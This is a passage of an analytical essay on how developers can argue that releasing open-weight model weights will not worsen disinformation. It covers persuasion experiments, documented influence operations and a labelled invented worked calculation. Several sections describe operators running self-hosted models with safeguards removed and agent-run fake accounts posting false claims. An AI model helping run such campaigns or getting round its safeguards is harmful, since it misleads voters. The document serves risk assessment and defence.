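The right comparison depends on the claim in the safety case. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the change in people's views after talking to a model with the change in deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue at length. That comparison suits a closed chatbot because it tests whether the model's influence resembles that of a fair discussion. For the contractor, the right comparison is the best open-weight model he already has. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to talk to one of four leading models or to watch an unrelated video. A developer could adapt this design by randomly assigning people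 to its new model, the best existing open-weight model or a neutral text.

The developer should derive the acceptable difference from a limit on harm. Suppose the complaints will reach 10,000 voters, and the developer decides that the new model may mislead at most 100 more of them than the existing one would. The largest acceptable difference is then one percentage point. If the complaints reached a million people, a difference of one percentage point would mean that the new model misled 10,000 more. The developer therefore needs to estimate reach, and recorded campaigns are the best source for that estimate.

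Ruling out a small difference takes a large experiment. If about 20% of readers believe the story, the developer needs at least 12,300 people in each group to show that the difference is below one percentage point, even if the two models are equally persuasive. Each group would have more people than Akbulut and colleagues had in all nine studies. For a limit of three points, about 1,400 per group could be enough. The model should pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below the limit. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because an experiment with 100 people per group could easily miss a difference of ten points.

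Passing the test is fairly strong evidence for a narrow claim, that the developer's model does not make this kind of message noticeably more persuasive in the languages and countries tested. Participants paid for their attention are generally easier to persuade than people who are scrolling, so a model that does no better than the existing one in the laboratory is unlikely to do much better outside it. The developer can't extend the claim from opinions to behaviour. Nor can it claim that the model won't make a campaign cheaper, because a model that passes could still run the forty accounts without staff.

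A model that fails a persuasion test is more persuasive when people pay attention, but this does not yet show that it would do more harm in an election. The operator of a closed model could release it with closer monitoring while gathering evidence on reach, whereas a developer that plans to publish the weights needs that evidence before release.

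## What recorded campaigns show about use and harm

Only evidence from real campaigns can show how many people they reach, because persuasion experiments can't measure this. Researchers have collected little such evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on how generative AI might harm the information environment, and found only nine that claimed to measure an impact. Most of the evidence comes from AI developers, security companies, journalists and fact-checkers, and each misses campaigns that the others can see.

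### What OpenAI found on its own service

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre's local staff apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and offered news sites their articles about the US-Iran conflict.

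OpenAI rated both operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and grades how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives separate ratings for the Iranian group's articles and its social media comments.

| Activity | Main use of ChatGPT | Signs of reach | Rating |
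|---|---|---|---|
| Russian front | Reports to superiors, plus some fake documents and scripts for audio clips | Press stories in Peru and Poland, fact checks, official denials | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Polishing articles and writing to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| Iranian comments | Writing comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |

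OpenAI gave the Russian operation the highest rating it has ever given, though the operation used the model mainly for office work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the episode that spread furthest. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed to support Bandera.

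A person could have written the email to the schools without a language model, so the rating measures how far the story spread and is almost no evidence of uplift. It also reflects one politician's reaction, so it does not show that many people believed anything false. OpenAI wrote that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

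The Iranian operation allows a better comparison because the same people used the same model for both articles and comments. The articles reached further because editors with established audiences published them. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and it also finds that campaigns that got into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The contractor's forty complaints about the polling-station queue are much more like the comments than the articles.

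This partly supports a developer's argument that writing contributes little to a campaign's reach. However, Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians produce text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years ago. Good writing may matter most where an editor decides whether to accept it. A threat model for disinformation should therefore include the contractor who switches from posting complaints to writing to a local newspaper.

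One of the Russian fakes resembles the story about the queue. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fake audio clip that the group released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The government denied this. Johnson reasonably treats such denials as a sign that a story has reached a mainstream audience, although an alert press office might also deny a story that few people have heard. Neither the clip nor the denial shows how many residents believed the claim.

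The operators' own reports are even weaker evidence of impact. OpenAI found that operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to please their superiors. Contractors have the same reason to exaggerate to their clients, so a safety case should not use leaked invoices or progress reports to measure harm.

### What developers can't see

Few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks score above 1 or 2 on the scale, according to Johnson. In June 2026, for example, the company reported on Chinese operators who posed as Americans opposed to new data centres. It found no evidence that the operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2 for these campaigns, and noted that OpenAI is not a neutral party because it wants to build data centres.

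The 30 operations include only those that used OpenAI's models, that OpenAI noticed, and that it chose to publish, so they can't show that AI-assisted campaigns rarely reach anyone. Other developers select their cases too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel and warns that they are not typical.

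Some misuse also looks like ordinary work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. A developer that can't tell which of these requests are abusive can't count the abusive ones. Even when it identifies a group misusing its model, it may see only part of the group's work. For instance, the operators described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) made videos with other companies' AI tools.

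OpenAI found the Russians in the October report partly because they typed their internal reports into ChatGPT. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have seen those reports or the fakes. Developers' reports can therefore prove that a kind of misuse happens and show how people do it, but they can't establish that it is rare. OpenAI's 30 mostly minor operations are especially weak evidence that an open-weight release is low-risk, because they only include people who used a monitored service.

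### Campaigns that ran open-weight models

The best-documented case of propagandists running their own language models is the Russian network CopyCop, also called Storm-1516. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts at least 300 websites the network created between January and September 2025, most of them posing as news outlets. Recorded Future judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence. The intelligence service reportedly helped pay for the computers that run the network's language models.

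Nobody outside the network has seen those computers, so the case for self-hosting depends on traces:

- Articles on the fake sites contained leftover text from a model, including a remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023.
- At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked a Russian state news agency for articles to fine-tune Western models.
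- In an interview on French television, his screen showed a program that starts Ollama, which people use to run models on their own machines.

Together these are fairly strong evidence that CopyCop runs its own models, but the evidence about which models it runs is weaker. Recorded Future names two modified copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as likely candidates, partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions.

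If that is right, a state-funded operation chose a small model whose safeguards an unrelated person had already removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of models with altered safeguards, so the operation had many to choose from. A worst-case test based on an intelligence agency spending a million dollars on fine-tuning would show what such an agency could do, but not what this network seems to have done.

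The small model also made mistakes. Some sites published its requests for clearer instructions instead of articles, and Recorded Future suspects that removing its safeguards made it worse at following orders. The company counts self-hosting among several marginal improvements in CopyCop's methods. A better open-weight model would make fewer such errors, which would help the network and deprive investigators of one of their main clues. Recorded cases of self-hosting therefore probably over-represent weak models and careless operators.

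CopyCop uses its language model mostly to fill its sites with rewritten articles from real news sources, so that a fabricated story looks as if it came from a working newspaper. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried a fabricated story or come up on social media. When the network plants a fabrication, often with a deepfake or a false whistleblower, sympathetic influencers spread it. Recorded Future found that these stories routinely reach 3 or 4 on the Breakout Scale and have reached 5.

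A developer that tested only whether its model's articles persuade people would miss this use, because the rewritten news doesn't have to persuade anyone. The relevant measure is how much time or money the network would need to fill 300 sites without the model. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this in *Generative propaganda*, a study of a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. With AI, the site published more, on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the site also gained money or staff, but it is better evidence of uplift than a list of detected campaigns.

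Other cases are harder to interpret. Leaked documents suggest that the Chinese company GoLaxy used generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). An opinion article in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) says that GoLaxy's public platform works with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. The company may use a different model for covert work. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) says that OpenAI found Russian-linked operators using DeepSeek. This does not show that the operators ran their own copy, because DeepSeek also offers its models through its own service.

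In September 2026, the New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents on Chinese open-weight models and deployed hundreds of them on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). The agents opened fake accounts, coordinated their messages and posted false claims with little human involvement. In most cases, the operators had turned off safeguards that would normally have prevented this.

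These campaigns are the closest recorded cases to a contractor whose forty accounts run without staff. The report describes them as crude. Its sources are security researchers and American officials who were not authorised to speak publicly, so outsiders can't easily check it. The report is good evidence that a developer should include agent-run accounts in its threat model, but showing harm would require evidence that real people read and believed the posts.

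### What fact checks can show

Fact-checkers start from what the public sees, so they can find false content whichever model produced it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by the charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster, covers 112 articles that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that AI had, or might have, created or altered. The researchers judged that 94 of the items gave a substantively false or misleading impression and that the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

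They then assessed each item with a harm model, which asks three questions:

1. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
3. Do those people have the means and the motivation to act on it, now or after hearing similar claims repeatedly?

An item has a "substantive potential" for harm only if the evidence supports a yes to all three questions and earlier research shows that similar claims contributed to similar effects in similar circumstances. Harm here means an objectively verifiable injury to someone's interests, so a false belief or brief anger does not count.

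On this test, 46 items had a substantive potential for harm and 66 had little or none. Of those 66, 17 were too close to accurate to matter, 19 were about trivial subjects and 24 had too few believers. In the remaining six, believers lacked the means or motivation to act on the claim.

The story about the two-hour queue would easily pass the first question, and the third too, because a voter who believes it can stay at home. The assessment would therefore depend on the second question. A few hundred believers might be enough to change the result of a close local contest, but even several thousand might not be enough in a safe seat.

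The model identifies potential harm, so the figure of 46 is not a count of people hurt or votes changed. Its reliance on earlier research guards against speculation, but could also lead assessors to dismiss harms without precedent, which are the most important to catch in a safety case about unforeseen misuse. Applying the model also takes judgement, and researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison warned that users might reach inconsistent findings. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues responded by having the team's results reviewed against a common standard.

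The study's 41% is the share of fact-checked false AI items that could do harm, and the share among all false AI content may be very different. Full Fact chooses claims that are spreading widely or might damage people's lives, and it usually drops investigations that find nothing false. Suppose 10,000 false AI items circulated and only 100 of them could do harm. If fact-checkers examined 46 of those 100 and 66 of the other 9,900, they would publish the same figures as the study, although the true share was 1%.

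It is also uncertain how many of the cases involved AI. The fact-checkers were sure that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases and almost certain in 13 more. They relied heavily on visible or audible faults, such as a soldier with three hands, and on watermarks, half of which came from Google's Gemini. A short written complaint would not show faults like these, and an open-weight model on a private computer need not add a watermark. Only two items featured text from a chatbot. The study is therefore much better evidence about fake videos and voices than about the posts that the contractor would order.

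Content with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of Full Fact's checks during the study period, and would have made up 8% a year earlier. Some of the increase may reflect better detection tools and more suspicious fact-checkers, but a developer would need strong evidence to argue that none of it reflects greater use of AI.

### A fake video in the 2026 midterms

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video was probably AI-generated, and independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the network that Recorded Future calls CopyCop. The network had made a similar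 accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate.

The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini and AI Overview repeated the false claim. None of the pages that AI Overview cited contained the accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes these errors to a "data void", a period in which a false story is online and no reliable source has yet answered it. It isn't clear that the Russians aimed the video at chatbots.

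A misuse case that considers only what people ask a model to write would miss this episode. Voters who asked a chatbot about the claim would have meant no harm, but the chatbot could still have made the claim seem more credible. A false report of a queue, made an hour before the polls close, would create the same kind of void. Before an election, the developer of a closed chatbot can test for this by planting a harmless invented story on a few web pages and checking whether the chatbot warns that its sources are thin. Anyone who connects an open-weight model to a search tool would have to run that test themselves.

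None of this evidence measures an effect on the vote. The view count includes people who scrolled on, disbelieved the video or lived outside Texas, and NewsGuard's test shows how the chatbots answered but not how many voters asked them. The council published its account the day before the election, and in the month since, no study seems to have tested whether the video changed anyone's vote. Researchers could compare voters who happened to see it with similar voters who did not, but many Texans had already voted by then, and those who saw the video probably differed politically from those who did not.

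### Whether the harm is overstated

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, have argued that fears about AI-made disinformation are overblown. One of their main reasons is that demand limits the consumption of false content more than supply does. People who want false stories can already find more than they will ever read, and most others pay little attention to them, so making them cheaper to produce may not increase the audience much.

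Their view fits the wider research summarised by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, which finds that misinformation has limited or no effect on attitudes and actions. Some who hold this view add that alarm about disinformation is itself harmful because it lowers confidence in democracy and raises support for restrictions on speech. The low ratings of most campaigns OpenAI has exposed also support this view, as does the field experiment in which eight weeks of quiet persuasion by a chatbot barely changed opinion.

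Others expect the speed and scale of AI to change this. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, said in August 2025 that propagandists could now develop and deliver campaigns with an efficiency "that we've never seen before", Axios reported. Agents strengthen the argument because they could do work that used to require staff, such as keeping accounts active and replying to people. Vlahčević Lisinski cites a NewsGuard finding that 34 false claims by Storm-1516 about France and Germany drew 274 million views, an average of about 8 million each. That is a lot of attention for a network that seems willing to repeat what works, although view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

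DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, holds that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. A safety case can separate the two questions in the same way, with one claim about what the model makes easier to produce and another about what effect that has.

The two sides have not agreed on a test, but their arguments imply what evidence should count against each of them. The sceptics' argument would be seriously weakened if agent-run accounts repeatedly built large audiences of real people without help from news outlets or influencers, since that would show that supply can create its own demand. A well-designed study that found an AI campaign had changed turnout or votes more than earlier campaigns did would be even stronger evidence against them. A high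 view count alone should not change their minds.

Those who expect AI agents to matter in disinformation should lower their estimate if campaigns run by agents become common over several elections and still attract few real readers. The successful campaigns may be the ones nobody detects, but if forecasters accept no finding as evidence against their prediction, it can't help anyone decide whether to release a model. They could name a measure in advance, such as the share of replies to known agent accounts that comes from real people, and ask platforms to publish it after each election.

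The two sides may also disagree partly because they have different sizes of effect in mind. A finding of small average effects on a national electorate doesn't rule out harm in a single district where forty votes decide the result. A developer could accept the sceptics' account of national opinion and still have to examine the contractor's campaign at one polling station.

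## A worked disinformation argument, and how a reviewer tests it

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model and has to argue that this will not make disinformation much worse. The developer, the model and the figures below are invented, but real developers would find the same gaps in their evidence.

### The claims and the evidence for them

The top claim is that, in the year after release, the model will not raise expected harm from disinformation above a stated limit. The developer measures harm by the number of people swayed, meaning those who come to believe a false story because of an operation. It sets the limit at 1,000 more people per operation than the same operation would sway using the best existing open-weight model. The developer assumes an operation that is larger than that of the contractor with the forty accounts and has $100,000 to spend on content.

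Five sub-claims support the top claim, and all of them have to be true.

| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Can a developer support it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | No other kind of operation would push the added harm above the limit | Separate searches by teams from different fields | Partly |
| Baseline | The comparison uses the model that operations would otherwise use | Dated tests of rival models with the same tools | Yes, but only for a few months |
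| Content | Modified copies write items that are slightly cheaper and at most 20% more persuasive | A cost trial, and a persuasion experiment with copies retrained for the purpose | Yes, for short posts in the languages tested |
| Distribution | Modified copies can't get many more items in front of readers than the existing model can | A trial in which copies run accounts against a platform's defences | No |
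| Harm | The number of people swayed is a fair measure of the harm done | Studies of what people do after believing a false story | Barely |

### An invented calculation

The operation can get its content in three ways. Staff can write items for $20 each, so $100,000 buys 5,000. The existing open-weight model costs $1.10 per item, including the wages of someone who checks the text, so the same budget buys about 91,000. The new model costs $1 per item, so the budget buys 100,000.

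However, the operation's accounts can place only 20,000 items, and each item gets 50 views. Items written by staff or the existing model sway 2 people per 1,000 views, and items from the new model sway 2.4.

| Source of content | Items written | Items placed | Views | People swayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5,000 | 5,000 | 250,000 | 500 |
| Existing model | 91,000 | 20,000 | 1 million | 2,000 |
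| New model | 100,000 | 20,000 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| New model, which also runs the accounts | 100,000 | 60,000 | 3 million | 7,200 |

If people run the accounts, the new model sways 400 more people than the existing one, well within the limit. If the new model can also run the accounts, which lets it place 60,000 items, it sways 5,200 more, over five times the limit.

The lower price adds nobody, because the existing model already writes over four times as many items as the accounts can place. Better persuasion alone adds 400 people, and tripling the number of items placed would add 4,000 even without better persuasion. The assumption about distribution therefore matters far more than those about the cost or persuasiveness of the text. The new model exceeds the limit if it places more than 25,000 items, only a quarter more than the existing model places.

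The number of items placed is an imperfect measure, because extra items may compete for the same readers. If tripling the items cut the views of each from 50 to 20, the operation would sway 2,880 people and the new model would stay within the limit. Measuring how many views by real people each model gets when it runs the accounts would settle the question. With the persuasion rates above, the new model stays within the limit if it gets no more than 1.25 million views where the existing model gets 1 million.

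The developer needs a platform's cooperation to measure this, because only the platform can estimate which views came from people. The developer could give modified copies of both models the same budget, software and starting accounts, and have them post harmless material, such as gardening tips, while the platform runs its usual defences. It would need to repeat the trial many times. A platform that catches one account often finds the others linked to it, so 20,000 posts from one run count as little more than one observation.

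### The reviewer's defeaters

A reviewer tests a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The most useful ones are ways a claim could be false even though the evidence for it is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the claim doesn't follow even if the evidence is sound. The paper's example is a safety case that a model can't help with cyberattacks, but its checklist of defeaters also includes questions about unplanned uses, and mentions disinformation and the misuse of open-weight models.

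**Missing actors.** The developer assumed an operation that can write more than it can place. A network with hundreds of websites and friendly influencers might be able to place everything it writes, so the new model's lower price would matter because it lets the network write more. The network would place about 91,000 items and sway 9,100 people with the existing model, and place 100,000 and sway 12,000 with the new one. The new model would therefore add 2,900 people, nearly three times the limit, without running any accounts.

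**A convenient baseline.** The "existing model" might be the developer's previous release, published three months earlier. The comparison would be accurate, but it would show the new model adding only 400 people. Compared with staff writers, the new model adds 1,900, of which the earlier release accounts for 1,500. The reviewer can ask for both comparisons.

A fairer baseline can also help the developer. Propagandists have reportedly run agents on existing open-weight models. If the existing model could place 40,000 items by running the accounts itself, it would sway 4,000 people, and the new model's worst case would fall from 5,200 additional people to 3,200.

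**Weak testing.** The figure of 2.4 people per 1,000 views comes from the developer's own attempt to make the model persuasive. If a better-equipped team could raise that above 3, the model would exceed the limit even with people running the accounts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate the worst a tampered model could do.

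The distribution trial could also give misleading results if the platform recognised the developer's posts by a hidden watermark. A real operation could remove the watermark, even one built into the model's weights, as Tse and colleagues point out.

**The top claim is about harm, but the calculation counts believers.** Barrett and colleagues warn against changing the meaning of a key term like this partway through an argument. Suppose the story is the two-hour queue at the polling station, and 5% of the people who believe it stay at home. The 400 additional believers then lead to 20 lost votes, and the 5,200 lead to 260. If all of those votes would have gone to one candidate in a race decided by 40 votes, only the larger number changes the result. The count also leaves out harm to people who believe nothing false, such as voters in a real queue whose complaints officials ignore after seeing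 so many fakes.

What the reviewer does with these defeaters depends on the method. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed one called Assurance 2.0, mainly for conventional systems such as aircraft controls and nuclear plants. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain, a defeater blocks the argument until someone resolves it in one of three ways:

- The developer shows that the defeater is wrong.
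- The developer accepts that it is right and changes the system or the argument.
- The developer keeps it as a residual doubt, after showing that the risk it poses is negligible.

In the invented case, the developer could answer the doubt about the baseline in a day by reporting both comparisons, although it would then have to defend the one it chose. It could answer the doubt about testing by giving the weights to an outside team before release. The objection about the website network is correct, so the developer would have to change the argument, perhaps by setting and justifying a different limit for such networks.

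Until someone runs the trial, the doubt about distribution stays open and the top claim has no support, however good the rest of the evidence is. The doubt can't count as residual because the possible effect is five times the limit. The reviewer could accept the narrower claim that the model adds about 400 people to an operation of this size if people still run its accounts.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers start with the defeaters that are likely to prove correct, would damage the argument most and take little effort to investigate. These criteria conflict over distribution, where the doubt is the most damaging but takes the most effort to resolve. A developer short of time will be tempted to resolve the easier defeaters first and may not get to distribution.

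A developer can also pad the case with doubts that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of these "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a standard record for each doubt, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind it and how much damage it could do. Padding is especially effective when confidence is measured by the share of defeaters resolved, a measure described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). A case that has resolved two of its five defeaters scores 40%. If the developer adds twenty trivial defeaters and dismisses them all, the score rises to 88%, although three serious ones are still open.

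### How much confidence the case deserves

The top claim is about risk, and confidence is how strongly someone should believe it. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sun, and such predictions may have come true 95% of the time in the past. The 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster and is separate from the forecast.

Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check whether the claims, if true, would logically establish the conclusion, and whether the evidence for them is strong enough. They then look for defeaters and assess any remaining doubts. The goal is an "indefeasible" case, one so thoroughly challenged that no credible new information would change the decision.

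Bloomfield and Rushby, who discuss AI systems in other work, require a near-complete understanding of how a system works and what its hazards are. This is a very high standard for a large language model, because nobody understands one that well or can predict how an online audience will react to its output. A reviewer can still use the method to find the weakest parts of the disinformation case.

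One of its tools measures how much a piece of evidence changes a reviewer's mind:

*weight* = log₁₀(*confidence after seeing the evidence* ÷ *confidence before*)

Suppose the reviewer was already 90% sure that the new model's posts would be at most 20% more persuasive, and the experiment raises this to 95%. The experiment's weight is then 0.02. A successful distribution trial that raised the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 90% would have a weight of 0.26, about eleven times as much. Bloomfield and Rushby call even 0.26 "rather lukewarm", but the comparison shows that the distribution trial is the better test to spend money on.

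Combining confidence across claims is harder. Suppose the reviewer is 90% confident in each of the other four sub-claims and 50% confident in the one about distribution. There are at least three ways to combine the figures:

| Method | Calculation | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the doubts | 1 − (4 × 0.1 + 0.5) | 10% |
| Multiply the confidences | 0.9⁴ × 0.5 | 33% |
| Take the average | (4 × 0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 5 | 82% |

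Barrett and colleagues tried the first two methods on a small part of their cyberattack case. They found that 95% confidence in that part required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, which they thought would be very hard to reach. A full safety case has many more components.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending those methods for general use because the results are almost always very low and take little account of how the argument works. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims relate to each other. An average suits claims that each cover a separate part of the problem, such as different hazards. Multiplication suits claims that build on each other and are all necessary, provided each figure assumes the earlier claims are true. They reworked the example from Barrett and colleagues and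 found that it was of this second kind and that the original answer of about 22% was correct.

The disinformation case is also of the second kind, because a good baseline can't make up for a false claim about distribution. A developer that reported 82% would have used the wrong formula, and a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell.

Different kinds of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence more quickly. If the account trial left a 30% doubt about distribution and a platform's records of past campaigns left a 20% doubt, together they would leave a 6% doubt, provided that any errors in them had unrelated causes. Confidence in the whole case would then rise to 62%. If both reflected the same outdated agent software, the trial might add nothing to the platform's records, leaving the doubt at 20%.

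Whether 62% is enough depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

*P* is the confidence in the argument, *R*₁ the risk if the argument is right and *R*₂ the risk without it. If *R*₁ is 400 additional people and *R*₂ is 5,200, the expected effect at 62% confidence is about 2,200 additional people, more than twice the limit of 1,000. A developer that reports only the 400 is assuming that its argument can't be wrong. To meet the limit, the developer needs at least 87.5% confidence in the argument, which means about 97% in each of the five sub-claims.

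All these percentages are judgements, and the people who make them often disagree. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the process repeatable by replacing the experts with 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 40 different roles. The copies estimated how likely each defeater was to prove correct, received a summary of the group's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, their probabilities matched the actual frequency of events more closely than those from the forecasting site Metaculus. For the cyberattack case, the method gave a 66% chance that evaluators under pressure would bias their choice of tasks.

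Ten repeat runs gave similar answers, but they could all be inaccurate. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. They would have no relevant measurements for the distribution claim, so a consistent answer would mostly reflect the model's training data.

Practitioners are sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues report that, of 19 practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and use them mainly to compare arguments, or parts of one argument. In the disinformation case, the 33% matters less than the fact that one claim accounts for most of the doubt.

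### Confirmation bias and independent review

The invented case could mislead even if all its evidence were accurate, because the developer chose what to measure. It ran the persuasion experiment, which was affordable and likely to give a reassuring result, rather than the distribution trial, which was expensive and might have stopped the launch.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases encourage this. "There is always a way to argue that something is safe," she writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, "whether it is or not." People trying to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is, a tendency called confirmation bias. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument for its safety.

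Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The accident review found that its safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", as Hawkins (2025) recounts in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. She has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* responds to this claim. That comparison is weaker evidence than the Nimrod, because drilling at sea may be more dangerous under any system of regulation.

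Leveson (2014), who prefers required procedures, argued in a mailing-list discussion that a company following a set process does not choose what to show the regulator, so confirmation bias cannot arise. Another contributor replied, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to aviation certifiers and to safety-case regulators, and that he saw no sign of systematic bias among the assessors. This is one person's experience, and it concerns reviewers more than the people who write the cases.

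Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also defend safety cases but concede more. They reject some criticisms, such as the idea that companies only ever write a safety case at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They add that people could ask the same questions of any safety activity. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

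Required procedures would help with part of the disinformation case. If a regulator specified the baseline, the attacker's budget and the account trial, the developer could not leave out a test because it feared the result. But a fixed list of tests covers only the misuses the regulator thought of. A rule written in 2024 might well have required a persuasion experiment and no test of agents, and a developer could have followed it exactly and missed most of the risk.

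In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby try to counter the bias from inside the argument. They propose that people search for defeaters by writing counterclaims and countercases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. Here, the counterclaim would be that the new model does raise harm above the limit. Someone defending it would look for the strongest evidence and would soon turn to the accounts, because nothing else in the calculation affects the total as much.

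Barrett and colleagues want several groups to test the safety case in turn. The team that writes the case first imagines that it has failed and asks why. The team's colleagues who did not work on the case then look for flaws, followed by outsiders such as testing organisations or government agencies. The team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial, in which the prosecution and the defence are both biased but their biases tend to cancel out.

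Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review that found an American missile defence system might launch by accident. Leveson describes what appears to be the same review, and reports that its findings delayed deployment by six months. In many of the accidental-launch scenarios, every component was working as intended. Leveson presents the result as support for her own hazard analysis method, while Barrett and colleagues credit the outsiders' different mindset. On either account, the reviewers found the problem by asking how the system could cause an accident, which is a different task from checking an argument that it would not.

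The comparison with a trial assumes that the two sides are reasonably well matched. A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning but can't show that a better-trained copy would run more accounts. A time limit like the 14 business days OpenAI set for changes to its gpt-oss tests would also rule out a distribution trial.

For an open-weight release, the reviewer therefore needs the weights, a budget for retraining them and the right to publish the findings, all well before the planned release date. The developer and the reviewer should also agree on the limit, the baseline and the design of the account trial before either sees a result.

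## Watching for misuse after release, and who must act

Reviewers can test a safety case only against what people know before release. In the following year, the contractor with the forty accounts may do something that nobody tested. The case therefore has to state what the developer will watch for and what it will do if it finds misuse. For a closed model, the developer can promise to monitor use, ban abusive accounts and, if necessary, withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. For an open-weight model, the developer can promise only to look for indirect signs of misuse, warn likely victims and change its next release.

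CAISI held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out how organisations monitor AI systems in use. The resulting report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes a participant who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Participants had not settled who should monitor a system, who should put things right after an incident, or what should prompt a new evaluation.

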